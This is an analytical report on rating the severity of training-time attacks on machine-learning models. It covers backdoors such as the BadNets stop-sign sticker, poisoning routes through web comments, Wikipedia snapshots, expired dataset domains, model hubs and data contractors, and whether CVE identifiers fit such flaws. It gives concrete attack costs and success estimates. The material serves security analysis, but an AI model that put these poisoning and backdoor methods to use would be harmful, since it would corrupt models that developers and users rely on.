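# Rating the real-world severity of training-time vulnerabilities in machine learning systems

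## How training-time attacks work and what a severity rating is for

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Its developers choose an architecture, which fixes the steps from input to output. They then run a training algorithm, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Anyone who can change the examples, the training code or the weights before the model goes into use can therefore change how it behaves. A training-time vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make such a change.

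*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known training-time attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, then image classifiers and language models. Security teams have established methods for naming, scoring and ranking software flaws, but those methods developed around defects in code. Training-time vulnerabilities fit them awkwardly, mostly because of how developers make models.

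### The training pipeline

The training pipeline consists of data collection, filtering, pretraining, fine-tuning and distribution. Often one organisation gathers a dataset, another trains a large general model on it, and many more adapt that model to their own products.

A complete outsider has the best chance of tampering with training data while it is being collected. Language models improve with more data, so developers scrape text from all over the public web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to make the best use of its computing budget. Nobody reads that much text before training on it, and an attacker only has to put something where a scraper will pick it up. Some datasets circulate as lists of web addresses without the content, so an attacker may be able to buy a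 listed domain and replace what it serves. An attacker can also break into an existing site. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in a threat table for Microsoft, describe a company that trains on futures data from a well-known and trusted website. An intruder who gets into that website can poison the company's training data at will.

Filtering removes duplicates, spam and low-quality material before training. It can also remove poisoned documents, but not reliably, because a few of them in a huge corpus are very hard to find. The filter is itself code, so anyone who can edit it can control what gets through. A dataset's publisher can also supply cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader check whether the content has changed. Hashes don't reveal poison that was already in the dataset when the publisher computed them.

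In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in raw text. An attacker who can reach the training code at this stage can attack the model without changing the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. An attacker who manipulates only that randomness might lower the model's accuracy on categories they choose.

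Fine-tuning trains the general model further on a much smaller set of examples, many of them written by hand. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, on ideal answers that people wrote and on people's comparisons between answers. One contributor's work makes up a far larger share of such a set than one page does of a web crawl. Poisoned data at this stage can make a word or phrase act as a universal jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse.

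Distribution is the last step, when users get the finished weights, often from a public repository. At this step, an attacker can edit the weights directly, or train a malicious model from scratch and offer it for download.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what the model learns. Some poisoning is crude and makes the model worse at everything, which ordinary performance checks tend to catch. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training, and it is harder to notice because it appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

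The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a detector that sorted them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copied sign, labelled the copies as speed limits and trained the detector on the originals and copies together. Because the square was the feature that best predicted the false labels, the detector learned the connection as it would any other, without any code that singled out the square.

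The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs tested

The figure was 90.3% for the yellow square, 94.2% for a sticker of a bomb, and 93.7% for a sticker of a flower. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

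On signs without stickers, the three poisoned detectors worked about as well as the unpoisoned one, with average accuracy between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0%. But for the detector poisoned using the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, down from 88.3%. A buyer who checked each category separately might well have noticed that drop.

A typical user tests a model only on examples held back from training and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some threshold, which Gu and colleagues write as *a*\*. The attacker therefore needs a model that reaches *a*\* on ordinary inputs and gives the wrong output on triggered ones. These requirements barely conflict, because the user's test set contains no triggers.

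It is easy to read too much into a high attack success rate, because attacks with the same rate can require very different things of the attacker. In this experiment, the attacker ran the whole training process and could change anything in it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) treats success rate as one measure among several. The others include efficiency, which relates the attack's effect to the amount of data the attacker must poison, and persistence, which is how well the behaviour survives further training or defences. The review also distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim does the training, from model poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

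### No faulty line to correct

The Code Red worm, which spread through Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, exploited an ordinary software flaw. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a set of interviews with industry, attributes the worm to an error in a single line of code. Engineers can find such an error, correct it and send out a patch, and server owners can check whether they are running the corrected version.

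The fault in a poisoned model is in its weights, and the program that runs it may be entirely correct. Nobody wrote the weights, and nobody can interpret them just by reading them. Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in the road-sign network that became active only when a sticker was present. They did this by comparing the network's activity on images with and without the sticker, so they had to know the trigger first, which a defender usually doesn't.

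Repair is also uncertain. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned US network and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of an equivalent made without poisoning, but only 61.6% on signs with the sticker. When they amplified the backdoor units twentyfold before retraining, accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the sticker. The backdoor therefore survived partial retraining in a weakened form, and the attacker could strengthen it, though this lowered accuracy on clean signs.

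In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and the company took it offline. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that taking a model offline may not be possible when it already runs on devices in the field. They add that nobody has a clear way to confirm that a "patched" model performs as well as the old one and lacks the same weakness. A developer who cleans the model but leaves open the route by which the poison got in may also find the next model poisoned.

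### What identifiers, scores and decision trees do

Four tools do most of the work when someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, and people often confuse their jobs.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID is a public identifier for one specific vulnerability and does not indicate how severe it is. Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign the IDs. CVE-2020-0674, for example, is a flaw in the Internet Explorer browser that let attackers run their own code on a victim's machine. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), IDs exist so that different parties can be confident they are discussing the same vulnerability.

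That judgement is made with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which uses a formula to combine a flaw's properties into a score from 0 to 10. The Internet Explorer flaw scored 7.5. In current versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and scores of 9.0 or more as critical. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes scores for the innate characteristics of each flaw and leaves organisations to adjust them for their own circumstances. When a supplier withholds information, the NVD bases the score on worst-case assumptions, so a flaw with no published details gets 10.0.

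Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives users an action to take instead of a number. Users follow a decision tree, answering a few questions about the flaw and their own position. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published SSVC in 2019, and the university's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) maintains it. For those who supply or run software, the mildest outcome is to defer, which CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* defines as "do not act at present". CERT/CC's *SSVC* documentation presents the system as an alternative to one-size-fits-all solutions, and organisations may adapt the trees to their needs.

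In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, they work on a fix during an embargo, and both sides agree on a date for making the flaw public. The CVE Program lists these steps among the common elements of disclosure policies but doesn't require any particular policy. The process depends on there being an identifiable party who can fix the flaw.

The four tools draw on three ideas that everyday speech tends to confuse: severity, risk and priority. Severity is how bad a flaw is if someone exploits it and how easily someone can do so, regardless of any one organisation's circumstances. Risk takes those circumstances into account. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe it informally as the impact on the business together with the likelihood of an attack. The NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS measures severity, not risk. Priority is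 how soon a given organisation should act.

If a carmaker and a photo archive both use the poisoned road-sign detector, the severity is the same for both, since a cheap sticker makes the detector read a stop sign as a speed limit sign about nine times in ten. The risk is higher for the carmaker, because a car that misreads a sign could kill someone, while the archive would only put the wrong caption on a photograph. The carmaker should therefore withdraw the model today, but the archive can probably wait for its next update.

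### Three test cases

Training-time attacks vary so much that a rating system could handle one kind well and fail on another. Three cases cover much of the range.

In the web case, an outsider plants text on public pages that may enter pretraining data. The attacker needs no account with the developer and no skill beyond publishing or editing a web page. But they don't know which crawlers will visit, what the filters will remove or which models will train on the result, and they may wait a long time to find out. If the attack works, it could affect several companies' models at once.

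In the hub case, an attacker uploads altered weights to a public model repository under a trustworthy-looking name. The attacker controls the weights completely and can measure the attack success rate before uploading, so the uncertainty is instead about whether anyone will choose the model. The potential audience is large. Fendley and colleagues report over 250 million downloads for the top four models on Hugging Face, the best-known such repository. But those are popular, established models, and an impostor would have to win some of their traffic by imitating them.

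In the contractor case, a paid data worker adds poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set. The worker has legitimate access to a small dataset that the developer will almost certainly use, so the attacker has to guess much less than in the web case. But the attacker must first get the job, and the employer may be able to trace bad examples to the worker who submitted them. The damage begins with one developer's model, though many people may go on to use that model.

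### The scoring question

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations picked poisoning, more than any other attack. None picked an attack on the machine learning supply chain, the category closest to the hub case. The sample was small. It included no startups and leaned towards security-conscious fields such as finance and healthcare, so companies in general were perhaps even less prepared.

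The interviewers asked researchers to register machine learning vulnerabilities in a trackable system like CVE, but wrote that it was unclear how to score them in a way that accounts for risk and impact. An organisation that read about a new attack also could not scan its own systems to learn whether the attack affected them.

The severity of training-time attacks is hard to rate because they require access to the training pipeline and depend on scale. The attacker has to get into a process that outsiders mostly cannot see. Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world for this reason, and the incidents they list, including Tay and Google's Gmail spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Severity depends partly on how easily someone can exploit a flaw, which for these attacks varies with how each developer collects,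 filters and handles its data.

Scale matters because we may learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one. Gu and colleagues also planted backdoors in a handwritten-digit recogniser, and the attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. They did not present that as a minimum. If a language model needed the same poisoning rate (poisoned material as a share of all training data), an attacker facing 11 trillion tokens would have to supply 1.1 trillion, which at a thousand tokens a page is more than a billion web pages. No lone outsider could do that, and the web case would hardly deserve a rating. If success instead depends on the poison count, the number of poisoned examples in the final training set, a large corpus gives much less protection, and the same outsider might need only as many pages as one person can write.

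## Whether a model that can be poisoned has a vulnerability

Before anyone can rate a poisoning finding, they have to decide what the flaw is and which product has it. This is harder than it sounds, because people use the word "vulnerability" for three different things:

- General susceptibility is the fact that a model learns from bad examples just as it learns from good ones.
- A pipeline weakness is a gap in one organisation's process, such as a scraper that downloads images from a list of old web addresses without checking their hashes.
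- A poisoned model is a particular set of weights that someone has already tampered with.

A carmaker's road-sign detector is susceptible to poisoning because neural networks in general are. If the carmaker buys training photographs from a firm that lets strangers edit the labels, its pipeline also has a weakness. The detector isn't poisoned until somebody uses that weakness. The carmaker can't do much about susceptibility, but it can change its supplier, and it can throw away a poisoned detector and train another.

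In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, Pispa and Halunen sort AI vulnerabilities by the phase of a system's life they affect. Their examples include poisoned pre-trained models in the development phase and poisoned training sets in the training phase. This helps users see which part of their own process to check. But a poisoned training set is the result of an attack, which is separate from the flaw that made the attack possible.

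### What counts as a vulnerability

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The cause can be a software defect, a design decision, a configuration, an unexpected interaction between systems or a change in the environment. Spring and colleagues point out that machine learning systems had no vulnerabilities involving stickers on stop signs until there were self-driving cars to read the signs.

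A pipeline weakness clearly fits this definition because it lets outsiders decide how a model behaves, which nearly every developer's policy forbids, at least implicitly. A poisoned model fits too, since anyone who knows the trigger can break the same policy. General susceptibility fits only in part. It is one condition for an attack, but an algorithm that learns from whatever it receives violates no policy until a pipeline weakness lets an attacker reach the data.

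In 2020 the CVE Program had no strict definition of a vulnerability and left the question largely to the organisations that assign CVE IDs. Its current rules, in force since August 2026, define the term in two parts. The first describes a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, to leak information, corrupt it or cut off access to it). The second repeats CERT/CC's wording. A finding that meets the definition must then satisfy further rules before it gets an ID, and these rules apply very differently to the three kinds of finding.

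General susceptibility to poisoning is hard to record as a CVE because a CVE record must name at least one affected product. When many products share flawed functionality, the CVE Program assigns one ID to cover them all if there is no secure way to use it. Otherwise, each product that fails to use it securely gets its own ID. The MD5 hash algorithm has a shared ID, CVE-2004-2761, because attackers can construct two different files with the same hash.

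A hospital that trains a small model on scans its own staff collected and labelled has a close to secure way to train it, while a developer that trains on trillions of scraped tokens does not. "Machine learning" is therefore too broad for a single vulnerability ID, and "pretraining on unvetted web text" would be a more plausible candidate.

Most training pipelines are private, and assigners should not give IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available. In the contractor case, the employer's failure to check its workers' examples is a real weakness, but it will probably never get an ID. The same gap in a public dataset or an open-source filtering tool could qualify. Even then, getting past an inherently imperfect detector does not normally count as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. In the web case, a planted page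 that gets through a spam filter is therefore weak evidence of a vulnerability in the filter.

A poisoned model has the strongest case for an ID because it has a name, usually a version, and a file that users can identify by its hash. The rules allow assigners to treat a product as vulnerable when someone has modified it to become malicious, such as by adding a backdoor. They also forbid IDs for general-purpose malicious code, so a poisoned model on a hub is close to borderline. An attacker who breaks into a developer's account and replaces the genuine weights has made a real product malicious, but an impostor uploaded under a similar name leaves the genuine product unchanged and looks more like malware.

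CVE assigners also must not give IDs to vulnerabilities that someone deliberately built for education or research. The road-sign detectors of Gu and colleagues therefore could not get IDs, and neither could any other model that researchers themselves poisoned for a study, even if the experiment showed that the attack works.

### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a 2025 post from the chipmaker, argues that models should almost never get CVE IDs. The argument has five premises:

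1. A CVE ID is for a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. A model is a static file of numbers. It does nothing until a framework (the software library that loads and runs it) or an application uses it, so exploitable flaws are in that surrounding code.
3. Most attacks on models exploit normal inference, the process of turning an input into an output. A model that misreads a doctored photograph is applying its weights as trained.
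4. These attacks work on models as a class, so an ID for one model would only restate that models are open to known attacks.
5. CVE IDs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", and people can apply fixes in frameworks and applications.

For any proposed ID, NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases and concludes that IDs should be assigned to frameworks and applications. It compares a model to a database. If an attacker extracts secrets from a database with crafted queries, the database has worked as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed the queries on.

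NVIDIA makes one exception, for cases where deliberately poisoned training data creates a reproducible backdoor in specific weights. Those weights may warrant an ID because people can track them as a distinct item. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain measures, such as checking where data and weights came from.

The first premise leaves out the half of the CVE Program's definition that covers security policies. That half was already in the program's rules in 2024, so NVIDIA was not working from an older text. The omission matters because a product can do exactly what its designers intended and still let an outsider violate a security policy.

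The second premise also has a possible counterexample, CVE-2019-8760. It identifies a flaw in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition lock, and Apple reported fixing it by improving the machine learning models. Apple gave no details, so it is hard to know how much of the fault lay in the weights. But Apple did treat a model as the thing to repair, and assigners should normally accept a supplier's judgement that its own product is vulnerable.

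The third premise is too broad, since a backdoored detector that reads a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign is also applying its weights as trained. NVIDIA's exception makes sense only if "intended function" means what the developer or user wanted, and under that definition many ordinary attacks would pass the first question too. The database comparison also fails for backdoors, because an application's programmer can learn what a malicious query looks like and block it, but can't screen out a trigger that nobody has found.

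As for the fifth premise, the current rules tell assigners to give IDs to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists. They also forbid assigners to base a decision solely on the type of technology, and they name AI and machine learning as examples. NVIDIA doesn't break that rule, because it gives other reasons, but an assigner could not adopt the title of NVIDIA's post alone as a policy.

The fourth premise is the most convincing. If every neural network is susceptible to poisoning, a separate record for each one would overwhelm users with identical warnings. This is a good argument against giving every model an ID for general susceptibility, but it doesn't apply to an ID for a specific poisoned model, which differs from clean models in a way that users urgently need to know about.

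### Spectre and gradient descent

Spectre, a processor flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2018, makes it hard to argue that flaws that follow from a design are not vulnerabilities. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can use them to work out passwords and other secrets. Intel, AMD and Arm designs all had the problem. The chips gave correct answers and worked as their designers intended, yet the two original variants received vulnerability IDs, CVE-2017-5753 and CVE-2017-5715.

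On a strict reading, Spectre fails NVIDIA's test, because it was not unique to one product and no chip had stopped performing its function. The IDs were still useful, because chipmakers, operating-system suppliers and browser developers all released partial defences, and customers could ask each of them about the same numbered flaw. An ID can therefore help people deal with a flaw that is structural, common to a whole industry and without a complete cure. But each of those suppliers had an update to ship, and no comparable update exists for models' learning from their data. Spectre is therefore a better precedent for a specific weak practice than for susceptibility to poisoning in general.

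CERT/CC went further in March 2020 with a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce the error. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence the inputs to such a model can force it to misclassify them. Suppose a network *f* with weights *θ* gives an input *x* the label *y*. The attacker can find another input *x′* such that

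|*x* − *x′*| < *ε*, but *f*(*θ*, *x′*) = *y′*

where *ε* is a small distance and *y′* is a different label. In the attacks that CERT/CC knew of, finding *x′* took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. One example was a Tesla that changed lanes on a closed course because of stickers on the road.

The note covers attacks on finished models rather than poisoning, but it is relevant as a precedent. CERT/CC described the problem as a vulnerability in the algorithm, although it knew of no specific practical solution and notified no suppliers, since the note was not about any one product. It recommended training on manipulated examples, which makes attacks harder but not impossible, and surrounding the model with ordinary security measures. It left the severity fields blank. When Spring and colleagues later tried to fill them in, they arrived at the maximum score, 10.0. CERT/CC could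 write a similar note on poisoning, but readers would find it just as hard to act on.

VU#425163 has a CERT/CC number but no CVE ID. Spring and colleagues checked the 2020 CVE rules to see whether it should have one. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no supplier could declare it vulnerable, but a limit on how often a classifier may be wrong could serve as a security policy. They compared the algorithm with floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions. Programmers know how to handle its rounding errors safely, so each program that doesn't gets its own ID. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train with gradient descent, which under the rules meant one ID for the algorithm.

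So the rules supported assigning an ID, but several CERT/CC analysts had reservations. They were concerned about the lack of an owner, and they noted that attackers can't reach every model trained by gradient descent. They also worried about organisations whose policies require them to promptly fix every flaw that has an ID, when the only known remedy was general defence. Spring and colleagues left the question open.

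### If algorithm flaws had numbers

Giving an unfixable flaw a CVE ID could oblige US government agencies to fix it, which nobody can do. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws with CVE IDs. Spring and colleagues explain that when government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the database".

Finding the affected systems would also be difficult. Security teams rely on scanners that read a product's version number and look up its flaws. Commercial products rarely reveal which algorithm trained their models, and suppliers might refuse to disclose it as a trade secret. Spring and colleagues think it possible that nobody would ever connect the IDs to a running system. Owners might instead learn that their systems are vulnerable but have no fix to install. A milder possibility is that owners would realise how much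 risk they had taken on and reconsider whether they need the system or should protect it better.

Assigning CVE IDs would also cause friction between professions. Machine learning researchers normally publish attacks without warning anyone first, whereas security teams expect time to prepare a fix. The researchers would probably wonder why a problem they had discussed for years now needed a CVE ID. Spring and colleagues still see some value in the IDs, because they would give both groups a common way to refer to the same flaw.

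They also consider giving IDs to individual trained models. Their example is a printed T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two popular person detectors. The IDs for those detectors could include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one. They expect at most several hundred such IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019. But every model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have open IDs. Researchers who thought an ID would hurt their reputation might stop sharing their models.

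Most of these objections concern flaws that all models have, so they are much weaker when someone has poisoned one particular model. Only that model would carry the ID, and the harm to its reputation would be deserved. Users could identify the file by its hash and stop using it.

Analysts at CERT/CC suggested recording general susceptibility in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw. "Buffer overflow", where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, is a CWE entry, while a buffer overflow in one version of one browser gets a CVE ID. General susceptibility is a fact about how models learn, so it fits better in the CWE, whose entries need no owner, version number or patch. In 2020 the catalogue had only one entry on attacks against machine learning, which covered manipulated inputs. Spring and colleagues counted at least ten more failure types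 it could add, including poisoning and backdoors. The CWE has since expanded into AI, and Cisco describes a working group from industry and government and the first AI-related entries.

In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) propose a new, separate database. They argue that CVE, CWE and the National Vulnerability Database were designed for static flaws in code and can't account for flaws that come from training data or model behaviour. Each entry in their database would have its own "AI-CVE" number and fields for the model, its data and the root cause. But their worked example is a general technique for finding out whether a certain record was in a model's training data, and it lists Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services as the affected products. NVIDIA's complaint is about a very similar practice,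 attaching a known family of attacks to product names. A new database would still need a rule for what qualifies for an entry.

The CVE Program has been slow to settle the matter. In December 2024 a member of its board called guidelines on AI urgent and warned that outside organisations might otherwise shape the scope of CVE IDs (CVE Program, 2024). A month later, the program's AI working group reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey asking members which cases should get IDs (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook on unsafe model loading and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model reads). Its position was close to NVIDIA's, that most problems arise in applications and not in models (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). Under the August 2026 rules, however, models are not excluded, and assigners who can't decide should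 err on the side of giving an ID.

### What the CVE list holds

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri built a system of AI agents in an actor-critic pattern, where one agent proposes a label and another criticises it. The system classified each entry as unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, or adversarial AI. It then matched the adversarial entries to attack types in the NIST (2025) taxonomy, which lists backdoor poisoning and model poisoning separately.

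About 1.57% of the entries, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. About 1,340 of these (1.05% of all entries) were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and about 670 (0.52%) concerned adversarial AI. Maugeri's abstract gives no separate figure for poisoning, but the adversarial class also covers other attacks, so poisoning can account for only part of the 670. Maugeri also warns that some of the taxonomy's categories are under-represented in the list.

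These shares are also approximate because the class is so small that even a low error rate could distort it. If the system wrongly labelled one in 400 of the unrelated entries as adversarial, it would add about 315 false entries, nearly half the size of the class. Maugeri recommends using more advanced language models and adding fuller sources, such as the complete security advisories.

The totals also depend on what a researcher counts as AI. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, counts 6,086 AI-related CVE IDs from 2018 to 2025, about three times Maugeri's total, though over a longer period. It puts only 114 of them, or 1.9%, under AI supply chain, a category that includes model registries and package managers. In Maugeri's study, the supply-chain class holds two-thirds of the AI entries. The two studies evidently define the supply chain differently,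 and neither figure measures how often anyone has poisoned a model. We would expect few poisoning entries under rules that exclude private pipelines and research models, even if attacks were common.

Ordinary code flaws in AI software are much easier to classify as vulnerabilities. CVE-2025-32434, for example, affects PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models. One common file format for saved models can contain program code as well as weights, so PyTorch has an option that is meant to load only the weights. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, an attacker could craft a file that ran code on the user's machine even with this option on. Version 2.6.0 fixed the problem. The record has a named product, a range of affected versions, a security guarantee that failed and a fix, and a scanner can find affected machines by checking the version number.

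An attacker could spread such a file through a public repository, as in the hub case. But if the file contains backdoored weights and no hidden code, PyTorch 2.6.0 will load it correctly, and the backdoor will work as it did before the update.

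## Access: how an attacker reaches the training pipeline

"Access to the training pipeline" can describe an anonymous commenter on a cooking blog page that a crawler later copies, or an engineer who can edit the training code. People often play down a poisoning finding because the attacker needs such access, but the phrase leaves out most of what matters about how hard the attack is.

It is more useful to sort attackers by what they must already hold before they start. From least to most, the positions are:

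1. Public web posting: an internet connection, and sometimes a free account on a website.
2. Control of a listed source: a web address from which a published dataset tells its users to download.
3. Upload rights on a model repository: an account there, and an altered model to put in it.
4. Data contracting: paid work writing or labelling training examples.
5. Employment: a login to the developer's own data, code or weights.

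Fewer people have the kinds of access further down this list, but those who do can be more confident that what they plant will reach a model. The order is approximate. For example, a repository account is free and a web address costs a few dollars, but the account holder also needs an altered model and someone to download it.

### From a comment box to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a stranger's text would get through. Their attacker is in the position of the web case and leaves comments in bulk on other people's websites. Their method, HalfLife, gives an inclusion probability, the chance that one attempted insertion ends up in the final training set:

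P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The three factors multiply to 0.134%, so 0.13% is a better figure than the 0.15% in the paper's introduction. The introduction doesn't explain the difference.

P(injectable) is the share of web pages where an outsider could add text. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models, and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

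P(captured) is the chance that a comment remains after software converts the page to plain text, removing menus and other clutter. The researchers replaced real comments in the archived pages with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran a common extraction tool, which kept 71.9% of them.

For P(not filtered), they used the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Simple rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses kept 28.8% of the pages. An English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% overall. The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%, and survival did not significantly improve when a language model rewrote the poison over several rounds to get past the filters. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment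 on a bad page will probably be filtered out whatever it says.

The 0.13% is the chance for a web page picked at random, but most pages have no comments, and an attacker can see that and skip them. For a comment that appears on a page, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. Graf and colleagues take 250 poisoned documents as the attacker's target, a figure from an experiment by Souly and colleagues, and conclude that the attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. At 0.13% the number is about 190,000 pages, but only about 6,300 of those would have comments. Anyone who quotes an inclusion probability therefore has to say what counts as an attempt, since here the choice changes the number of attempts by a factor of about thirty.

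In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only about 23% let people comment without an account. If the attacker comments only on those pages, and they are otherwise typical, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%.

Graf and colleagues also posted nothing on real websites, because doing so could have harmed the sites and their users. They tested posting only on private copies of WordPress, the most common commenting platform. Their simulation replaced comments that had already got past spam filters and moderators and stayed up until a crawler came. It therefore can't measure how many new comments would do the same, or how often a crawler would return to a page after the attacker had posted there. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter quite differently, which could raise or lower the figure.

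The inclusion probability also depends on the kind of poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on documents that had already passed the filters, a claim that one company was better than another remained in 65.3% of them, a jailbreak trigger in 6.7%, and a string of garbled characters in 1.2%. Propaganda would therefore get into such a developer's training data far more often than most backdoors would.

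Anyone can pay to put advertising text on thousands of sites, but P(captured) for that text is practically zero, so this route fails whatever the other factors are. Of more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them. None of the slots contained a text advertisement. When a crawler that does run scripts revisited 10,000 pages, most of the advertisements loaded, but inside sealed frames that text extraction could not read. The few slots with readable text contained only Google's own filler or stray code.

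Wikipedia is a more obvious target than blog comments. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever is on the page when they are taken. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could use the predictable snapshot schedule to get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone would reach these rates in practice, because Wikipedia blocks accounts that edit too fast. Wikipedia also makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so 6.5% of it is about 0.004% of the corpus. Comments on every page that accepts them could affect about thirty times as many documents, though Wikipedia's are probably of higher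 quality.

### Sixty dollars in 2023

Carlini and colleagues are better known for their findings on datasets that circulate as lists of web addresses, such as LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. Users may download the images years after the list is published, when some of the domains have expired and are for sale. An attacker who buys a domain can replace its images but not their captions.

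"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates how much an attacker would spend to control part of a dataset by buying expired domains that host its images. At July 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of each dataset studied cost no more than about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces. Older datasets had more expired domains, but even COYO-700M, which came out while the paper was being written, had 0.1% of its images on domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000 on the day of its release.

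Buying a domain helps an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack. The one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of 3.3 million images, belonged to a speculator showing advertisements, and they found nothing malicious in LAION-400M.

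The $60 figure is now mostly of historical interest. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image: LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi, LAION-1B-nolang, CC3M and Conceptual 12M. The most popular download tool can now check the hashes, but the check is optional.

Some users might reasonably leave the hash check off, because it can reject many harmless images. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A strict check would therefore discard about 60% of the images that a user could still download. COYO-700M uses a looser hash that tolerates small changes, but a capable attacker can fool it. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon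 RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no image hashes when Carlini and colleagues revised it. This route therefore remains open against anyone who skips the check or uses a dataset without strict hashes.

### Uploads, contracts and jobs

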